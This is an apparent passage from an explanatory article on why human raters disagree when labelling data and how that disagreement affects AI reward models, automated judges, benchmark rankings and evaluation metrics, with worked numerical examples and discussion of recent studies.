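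They argue that many such labels are *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion on the question. Other labels reflect preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One person gave a rating of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

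The researchers classified 44 repeated ratings from one collection that differed by at least 15 points. They called 57% non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These percentages apply only to inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, but the person who rated "Hello" may have compared the reply with better alternatives on one occasion and worse ones on another.

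### What demographic differences can explain

Raters bring different experiences to the task, and there is some evidence that age, gender, race or politics helps explain their disagreements on socially sensitive questions. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to label random social media comments as toxic. Xu and Jurgens cite similar findings for political and racial attitudes.

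Demographic differences explain much less of the disagreement in other labelling tasks. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographics do not consistently explain why people disagree about how similar words are, what sentiment a text expresses or whether one statement follows from another. Adding demographic information may do little to improve software that predicts people's labels. Even for offensive language, one 2024 study found that moral values influenced people's judgements more than geographic or cultural background did.

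Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring an individual's labels from a group average. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another call a comment toxic. The probability that two people from different groups disagree is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5), or 50%. For two people from the first group, it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. The difference between the groups may be real and important, but it accounts for almost none of the disagreement between individuals.

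Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, ideological, psychological or behavioural traits predicted who would rate similar requests inconsistently. The traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot avoid it by recruiting people with particular traits.

### A statistical model of labels

Chew and colleagues tried to measure several causes of disagreement at once. In their model, the label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends partly on μ_j, the meaning that people in general find in the item. Four other quantities can move the label away from that meaning. In the examples below, adapted from theirs, Ames and Boyd label remarks as offensive or not offensive.

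| Quantity | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ_ij | A stable personal interpretation | Ames always labels "You're being ridiculous" as offensive, and Boyd never does. |
| β_j | The difficulty of the item | Neither can decide about "Oh, that's just perfect", and both change their answers. |
| ρ_i | A rater's general tendency | Boyd considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. |
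| σ_ijt | A slip on one occasion | Boyd, who does not find a remark offensive, once clicks the wrong button. |

If everyone should give an item the same label, the δ term is zero and any departure from μ_j is an error. If people can legitimately read an item differently, each person has their own true label, μ_j + δ_ij. The δ term resembles the stable pattern noise in court sentences, except that Chew and colleagues do not assume it is unwanted. If each person labels an item only once, researchers cannot tell whether a difference comes from δ or from a one-off mistake.

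They applied the model to VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel and colleagues created in 2024 to distinguish variation from error. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same four saw all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them, and judged whether each made sense. Chew and colleagues predicted these judgements with the equation

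log-odds that a judge accepts a label = constant + author + judge + item + (author–judge pair).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection. The last term is positive when a judge accepts an author's labels more often than expected from the judge's general leniency and the author's general quality. For an average judge, author and item, the chance of acceptance was about 90%. The table shows the variance from each source and its share of the total.

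| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Author–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Author | 0.02 | 1% |

The judges differed greatly in strictness. By these figures, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept a typical label 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept it 97% of the time. Acceptance also depended on the item, because some labels and reasons were hard for anyone to accept.

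Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their results support a more mixed conclusion. By their own test, individual truths should make the variances for authors and author–judge pairs much larger than the variance for items, and both are smaller. They also treat large differences between judges as a sign of personal standards, but a strict judge and a lenient one could read the sentences the same way. The variance for pairs is the most direct evidence of people who interpret sentences alike, and it is only a tenth of the total. Four raters form 16 author–judge pairs only if the count includes people judging their own labels, and people may find their own reasoning easier to accept.

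Another of their results is better evidence for legitimate variation. Items they classed as ambiguous had about nine times the odds of receiving a label that differed from the consensus. This is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. But the labellers had lower odds of rejecting their own labels on these items than on others (odds ratio 0.68). They stood by labels that their colleagues had not chosen, which carelessness does not easily explain.

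Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable differences can come from a shared shortcut or from unequal expertise, and that four raters on one task are too few to settle the matter. A study that could settle it would need more raters, repeated labels and information about each rater's knowledge.

### Stable habits in people's explanations

Chen and colleagues found more evidence of stable differences among the four VariErr raters. One rater chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. The raters also explained their labels differently, with one tending to write the longest explanations and another using words such as "may" and "might" more than the others.

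To test how recognisable these habits were, Chen and colleagues trained a program to identify the rater from a label and its explanation. They converted each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed the part that matched the embedding of the original sentences. The program identified the rater of a single annotation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time, because averaging largely cancelled out the content of individual items and left the person's habits.

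Random carelessness could not produce such a stable pattern. But the program could recognise someone who always writes long explanations, even if that person understood every sentence exactly as the others did. The label was also part of the input, so a rater's preference for "neither" would help identify them too. The results show that raters have consistent individual habits, but not how much of their disagreement comes from differences in how they read.

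### Telling error from legitimate variation

The simplest way to separate real disagreement from noise is to ask each person the same question more than once. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave in social situations, treats differences between people as preferences and differences within one person's repeated answers as noise. Its overall results give more weight to people whose answers are more stable. This reduces the influence of careless clicking, but it also gives a lot of weight to anyone who consistently misreads the question.

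Giving consistent raters more influence can also change which opinions prevail. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers take this to mean that unstable judgements tend to be more lenient. But the scale may explain part of the difference, because someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, whether or not they have thought about the requests.

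*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their choices more reliably when they had called an answer "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences, which made the labels more reliable but removed the close cases in which people may have good reasons to differ.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read while choosing between two answers. Rereading was associated with agreement, while longer paths through the text and repeated loops were associated with disagreement. A long path may mean that an item is difficult, but it can't show whether the rater eventually understood it.

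Asking raters for reasons can reveal errors that a consistency check would miss. If Boyd labels the painkiller answer "safe" twice and explains that the patient is young, the developer can see that Boyd overlooked the patient's age, which is 82. But stated reasons can be wrong, because people often misjudge what influenced them, as the magistrates did when they ranked their cues. Raters may also invent a good reason for a label they chose carelessly.

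VariErr addresses part of this problem by having people judge their own labels later. Someone who no longer accepts a label and its reason has probably made an error, or has at least changed standards, but someone who still accepts them may be repeating a mistake. Chew and colleagues found that the four raters differed widely in how often they rejected their own labels. Some of this difference may reflect how strictly each person judged rather than how many errors each had made.

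None of these checks reveals that two people have consistently answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria, or comparing answers to several related items. The developer could tell Ames and Boyd the patient's age and bleeding risk, define "harmful", and ask both to label the painkiller answer again. If Boyd changes the label, the original disagreement came from a missed fact or an unclear question. If Boyd keeps it because pain relief seems worth the risk, another round of labelling will not show who is right. The developer then has to decide whether the chatbot should follow one policy on that risk or leave the choice to the patient.

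## What label disagreement does to AI evaluation scores

Most evaluations score an AI system by how often it matches the gold label, the single answer treated as correct, which is usually the one most raters chose. This works well when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, but badly when they disagree because their opinions differ.

### Mistakes and divided opinions

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and each of five raters gives it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are right. The probability of this is

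10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If five raters are each independently right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. Voting also reduces inconsistency. If the five share a leaning but each independently follows it only 80% of the time, the majority follows it 94% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody makes a mistake, but 60% of the people the developer could hire prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. By the same formula, with *p* = 0.6, a new panel of five raters will choose A by majority vote only 68% of the time. Two separate panels of five would choose the same gold label only 57% of the time.

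A larger panel makes the label more stable. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the majority of a panel of 101 raters would choose A about 98% of the time. But nobody could tell from the gold label that 40% of people prefer B.

An unstable gold label limits how high any system can score. Suppose everyone agrees on 70 of the 100 items in a test, and opinion splits 60 to 40 on the other 30. A system that always gives the more popular answer will match the gold label on all of the 70 and, on average, on about 20 of the 30. Its expected score is about 90%, and no system can do better on average unless it can predict where one panel's labels will differ from the more popular answer.

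The instability also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems give different answers to 20 of the divided items, and each gives the more popular answer to 10 of them. They are equally good, but the difference between their scores will vary from panel to panel with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A new panel could easily reverse a 4-point lead.

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) may have run into such a limit in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. They trained AI models to recognise tweets that leave part of an argument unstated. One tweeter, for example, refused a Covid vaccine because they wanted to have babies, but didn't state the belief that the vaccine causes infertility. Five people had labelled each of 1,482 tweets, and they disagreed on 37% of them.

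The researchers measured success with *macro-F1*, which scores each label on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores across labels. Their best models scored about 0.67. Increasing the training data from 300 tweets to 1,334 made almost no difference, and neither did adding information about the structure of each argument. The errors were concentrated on the tweets people disagreed about.

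Pastor and Oostdijk suggest that this ceiling may come from the task itself rather than the models. That is plausible, but all their strongest systems used the same fairly small language model, so a larger one might have done better.

### How a vote hides strong preferences

A majority vote ignores how much each person cares. Suppose that, compared with answer B, answer A leaves 60% of users better off by 1 and the other 40% worse off by 3. A wins the vote, but its average value is

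(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an invented example of how this could happen when a company trains a chatbot on people's preferences. The chatbot advises students applying to American colleges. Most of the company's customers have high incomes, so they prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The company therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most students gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice that could have helped them pay for college.

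In this example, the reward model's input leaves out each rater's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It includes who the rater is, what instructions they had and what mood they were in.

Reward models usually assume that each answer has a single score, *u*, and that

probability of preferring A to B = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

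If 60% of raters choose A over B, the best fit makes A's score higher than B's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would still be 0.41 if the minority lost 300 instead of 3.

With more than two answers, even the majority's preference may not decide the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this method ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a rater prefers an answer over an alternative, averaged across all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

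For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model will score B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored highest. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer included.

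Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6.

If the only hidden context is random error of the same size for every answer, people will still choose the better answer more often, and the Borda count will rank the answers correctly. As with majority voting, incorrect rankings come from real differences between people.

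Developers can instead ask raters for numerical scores and fit the reward model to them by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this recovers each answer's average value, so B would beat A in the first example. However, the average is meaningful only if one rater's −3 represents the same loss as another's, and people often use scales differently.

They also propose a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model was not given information about which raters had done which, but the method still detected the conflict between the two aims. When the researchers penalised answers with widely spread scores, the model was less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training. A wide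 spread can show a developer that raters disagree, but not who would lose from a particular answer.

### Automated judges

Developers check AI judges by comparing their ratings with human gold labels, so unstable labels affect the check as well.

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested AI judges at different levels of human agreement. Their dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional scriptwriters about everyday tasks such as planning a trip. AI models wrote alternatives to the scriptwriters' next lines. Five people compared each alternative with the scriptwriter's line for content and style, and said whether the alternative was a reasonable continuation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

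The table shows how well an AI judge agreed with the score that the largest number of people had chosen.

| People who chose the winning score | AI judge using a five-point scale | AI judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Both kinds of judge agreed with people much more closely when the people agreed with each other, though the two kinds are not directly comparable because a yes-or-no answer is easier to match by chance. Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty.

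Difficulty is only one possible explanation. If only two of five people chose the winning score, a sixth might well have chosen a different one, so even an excellent judge would often fail to match it. People also agreed most about two kinds of item the researchers had included as checks: lines picked at random and rephrasings of the writer's own line. These easy items probably raised the judges' results in the bottom row.

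Human disagreement does not explain all of the errors, because the judge with the five-point scale reached only 0.63 even on items where all five people gave the same score.

These results also show how a developer could make a judge look better by removing disputed items from the test. The remaining items would mainly be the ones the judge does best on, but its users would still give it disputed items.

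### Items with several reasonable ratings

A rater can sometimes see a good case for more than one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing such a rater to pick one can make a good AI judge look bad.

Suppose 100 people rate the chatbot's answer about the painkiller. Thirty think "harmful" is the only reasonable label, 30 think "not harmful" is, and 40 could defend either. If the form allows only one label, the result depends on how those 40 choose. If they all give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, 30% of the raters will choose "harmful". If they are all cautious, 70% will. An AI judge could assess the answer exactly as the raters do and still appear to be wrong, because it chooses the other label when both are defensible.

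Guerdan and colleagues compare this *forced choice* with asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable. Their statistical model separates three reasons why forced choices vary: people interpret the item differently, they make mistakes, and they have to pick one label when several seem reasonable. Forced choices alone aren't enough to tell how much each reason contributes. If 50% of raters choose "harmful", they may be evenly divided, or all of them may consider both labels reasonable.

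In one study, researchers tested five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for more than one reasonable rating per comment. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal, though the difference may be smaller for other tasks and models. The researchers' model of the raters also assumes that everyone is equally prone to error and breaks ties in the same way, which is unlikely to be quite true.

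A simpler remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. The developer would then know which items are open to interpretation before testing any judge on them.

### How stable rankings are

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the ranking of AI systems depends on who rates them. Its main test used human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. Sixty-five people had judged answers from six 2023 chatbots, and two people who rated the same answer agreed only 53% of the time on average.

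The researchers repeatedly removed some of the raters at random and ranked the chatbots again. The average standard deviation of a chatbot's rank was 0.259 places with majority voting and 0.197 with their own method, also called STABLEVAL.

STABLEVAL estimates how reliable each rater is and gives a system partial credit when the correct label is uncertain. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be correct or incorrect before anyone rates it. Ames, who is right 90% of the time, calls it correct. Boyd and a third rater, who are each right 60% of the time, call it incorrect. If their errors are independent, the odds that the answer is correct are

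(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4.

This is a probability of 80%, so the system receives 0.8 of a point. A majority vote would give it nothing.

The improvement was limited. When Bonagiri and colleagues used all the raters, STABLEVAL and majority voting ranked the six chatbots in the same order. On two other datasets, every method produced perfectly stable rankings, but each dataset had only two systems to rank. On a fourth, with two raters and 39 medical summaries, STABLEVAL's rankings were less stable than majority voting's, shifting by 0.587 places against 0.503. In simulations, STABLEVAL estimated the systems' scores less accurately than majority voting with three labels per item, but more accurately with five or more.

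The method also assumes that every item has one true quality level. If Ames and Boyd disagree about values, Boyd's estimated "reliability" may only measure how often Boyd agrees with the others. Giving Boyd less influence would then make the ranking more stable by partly ignoring a minority.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers counted ties. GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second when a tie counted as half a win, but they swapped places when it counted as a full win. Recruiting more raters would not settle how to count a tie.

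### Errors that an overall score hides

Two systems can have similar scores and make opposite mistakes. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34.1% of them.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement. When the raters saw 96 of the comments a second time, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average. If slips were equally likely on every comment, three raters with the same opinions and that level of consistency would disagree on only about 10% of comments.

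Bazaid and Zubiaga compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with two smaller Arabic language models they trained on the majority labels. On the three dialects combined, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80, and the better of the smaller models had 0.77. Across the tests, the models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that people disagreed about, compared with 9–23% of the comments they agreed on.

Of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, 71–86% were comments it wrongly labelled sexist, compared with 42–58% for the smaller models. When only one of the three raters had labelled a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra did so 51–59% of the time. The smaller models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three raters considered sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

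A platform that looked only at the overall scores might treat the systems as nearly interchangeable, but its users would notice different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra would wrongly flag many religious comments about modesty, while the smaller models would leave up more comments that tell women what their role should be.

Some labels counted as errors matched the judgement of a minority of raters. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 19 misclassified comments that made insulting generalisations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". One of the three raters had called 14 of them sexist, so a system that labelled those 14 sexist matched that rater's judgement.

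Disagreement among raters cannot explain all the errors, though. Of 35 comments giving religious or modesty advice that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist, all three raters had labelled 23 not sexist. The model made these errors even when the researchers gave it the raters' definition of sexism.

The study is good evidence that similar scores can hide different errors. Its figures may not apply to ordinary YouTube comments, because the researchers deliberately included more comments that were likely to be sexist. Three raters are also too few to identify every disputed comment. If the community splits 60 to 40 on a comment, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time.

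### Scoring a system against all the votes

Instead of comparing a system's answer with the majority's, an evaluator can compare the probability it gives with the share of raters who chose each label. One measure of the difference is the *Manhattan distance*. For two labels, it is

distance = 2 × |share of raters who chose "harmful" − system's probability of "harmful"|.

It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the system is certain of one label and every rater chose the other. The table applies it to three invented systems and four answers, each labelled by five raters.

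| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when 5 of 5 raters say "harmful" | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| When 3 of 5 do | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| When 2 of 5 do | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| When none do | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

All three systems give the majority's label the highest probability on every item, so their accuracy is the same. Only the distance shows that Z's probabilities are close to the raters' votes. X puts nearly all its probability on one label even where the raters are split, while Y spreads its probability across the labels on every item.

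The distance can mislead an evaluator who looks only at disputed answers. On the two answers that split the raters, Y's average distance is 0.1 and X's is 0.8, although Y has not learned which answers are disputed. Pastor and Oostdijk point out this weakness and recommend also using other measures, such as the gap between a system's average probability for answers that everyone called harmful and its average for answers that nobody did. This gap is 1 for X, 0.8 for Z and 0.1 for Y.

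They also trained a model to predict how the five votes on each tweet would split. Its macro-F1 was almost the same as their standard model's (0.675 against 0.671), but its average distance from the votes was 13% lower. It predicted the exact split for 23.8% of the tweets, compared with 14.6% for the standard model. Someone who compared only the macro-F1 scores would have missed these improvements.

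The distance between a system's prediction and the votes also depends partly on chance. If opinion is split 60 to 40, even a system that predicts that split exactly will have an average distance of 0.33 from the votes of five random raters. Evaluators should therefore use distances to compare systems on the same votes, and not expect any system to reach zero.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

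The best remedy depends on why the raters disagreed.

| Cause | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raters answered different questions | Clearer questions | Differences in values |
| One label mixes facts and values | Separate ratings | How to combine them |
| Raters slip or change their minds | Repeat labels and several raters | Mistakes they repeat or share |
| The population is divided | More raters and label distributions | Which view to act on |
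| Individual raters differ reliably | Models of individual raters | The views of people who did not take part |

Clarifying the question should usually come first, because the other remedies would only measure the confusion more precisely. The developer could replace "Is this answer harmful?" with "Could someone who follows this advice need hospital treatment?" The second question is mainly factual, so the developer can ask separately whether the risk is worth the pain relief. But people's verdicts on a whole item may differ from the verdicts produced by applying a rule to their factual ratings, as happened with the dress code and the school meals, so the developer has to check whether the rule produces the intended verdicts.

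If raters label the same items a second time, the developer can tell whether they disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. A random sample of items is enough to estimate their consistency.

Measuring how a population divides on an item takes many more raters than most datasets have. If 60% of the population would choose a label, an estimate of that share from five raters has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Estimating it to within 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 92 raters for that item. A developer with a limited budget could start with a few raters on every item and add more where they disagree, but this would miss items on which the first few agreed by chance.

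In the Arabic study, Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some of the smaller models on the share of raters who chose each label instead of on the majority label. The models' macro-F1 did not clearly change. In seven of eight comparisons, their predictions moved closer to the raters' votes on disputed comments, but in six of the eight they moved further from the votes on undisputed comments. The models seem to have become less certain in general, without learning much about which comments people dispute.

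In the same study, researchers trained models to predict each rater's label separately. These models' predictions were the closest to the votes on average, but they identified disputed comments no more reliably. The researchers tested them only on the raters who had supplied the training labels, so the results do not show whether such models can predict other people's judgements.

### Objections to keeping disagreement

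Keeping every label means keeping the mistaken ones too. If two of five raters overlook that the patient is 82 and call the painkiller answer safe, the label distribution shows the answer as 40% safe. A system trained on such labels would learn to repeat the oversight. When a question has a checkable answer, the developer should therefore look it up or correct the raters instead of preserving their votes.

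A rater's voting history can sometimes help find mistakes. Pastor and Oostdijk found that when the other four raters all agreed, one person voted against them 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. A dissenting vote from someone who almost never dissents may be a mistake, but that person may also have noticed something the others missed, so the developer should ask for a reason before deleting the vote.

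Strict guidelines can make raters agree by having them answer the wrong question. If a developer defined a harmful answer as one that contains a word from a prohibited list, raters would agree almost perfectly, but they would pass dangerous medical advice that contained none of those words.

A milder version of this problem may have affected UPHELD. In pilot studies, people struggled to say which of two reasonable lines was more reasonable, and asking them to choose lowered agreement. Subasic and colleagues therefore asked only whether each line was reasonable. The AI models received similar scores on this question, although they differed in content and style. The models may have been equally reasonable, but a test that nearly every line passes can't be used to tell which lines are better.

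### When an evaluation needs one answer

Some uses require a single decision even when raters disagree. A content filter, for example, has to either show an answer or block it. A developer who has kept the label distribution can make this decision with a threshold, such as blocking any answer that at least 25% of raters call harmful. Guerdan and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a policy decision.

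A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, which treats one person's gain as equal to another's loss. Under the formula for treatment decisions, the gains of 1 and losses of 3 in the earlier example give a threshold of 25%. Raters can help estimate the gains and losses, but the developer still has to decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

The developer also has to decide whose labels to count. Doctors, patients in severe pain and people who have had a stomach bleed might label the answer about the painkiller differently. Ordinary majority labels reflect the views of whoever happened to do the rating. In *jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer specifies which kinds of people make up the jury, and a model predicts how individual raters would label an item. This lets other people see the choice of jury and object to it,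 though it does not determine which jury is right.
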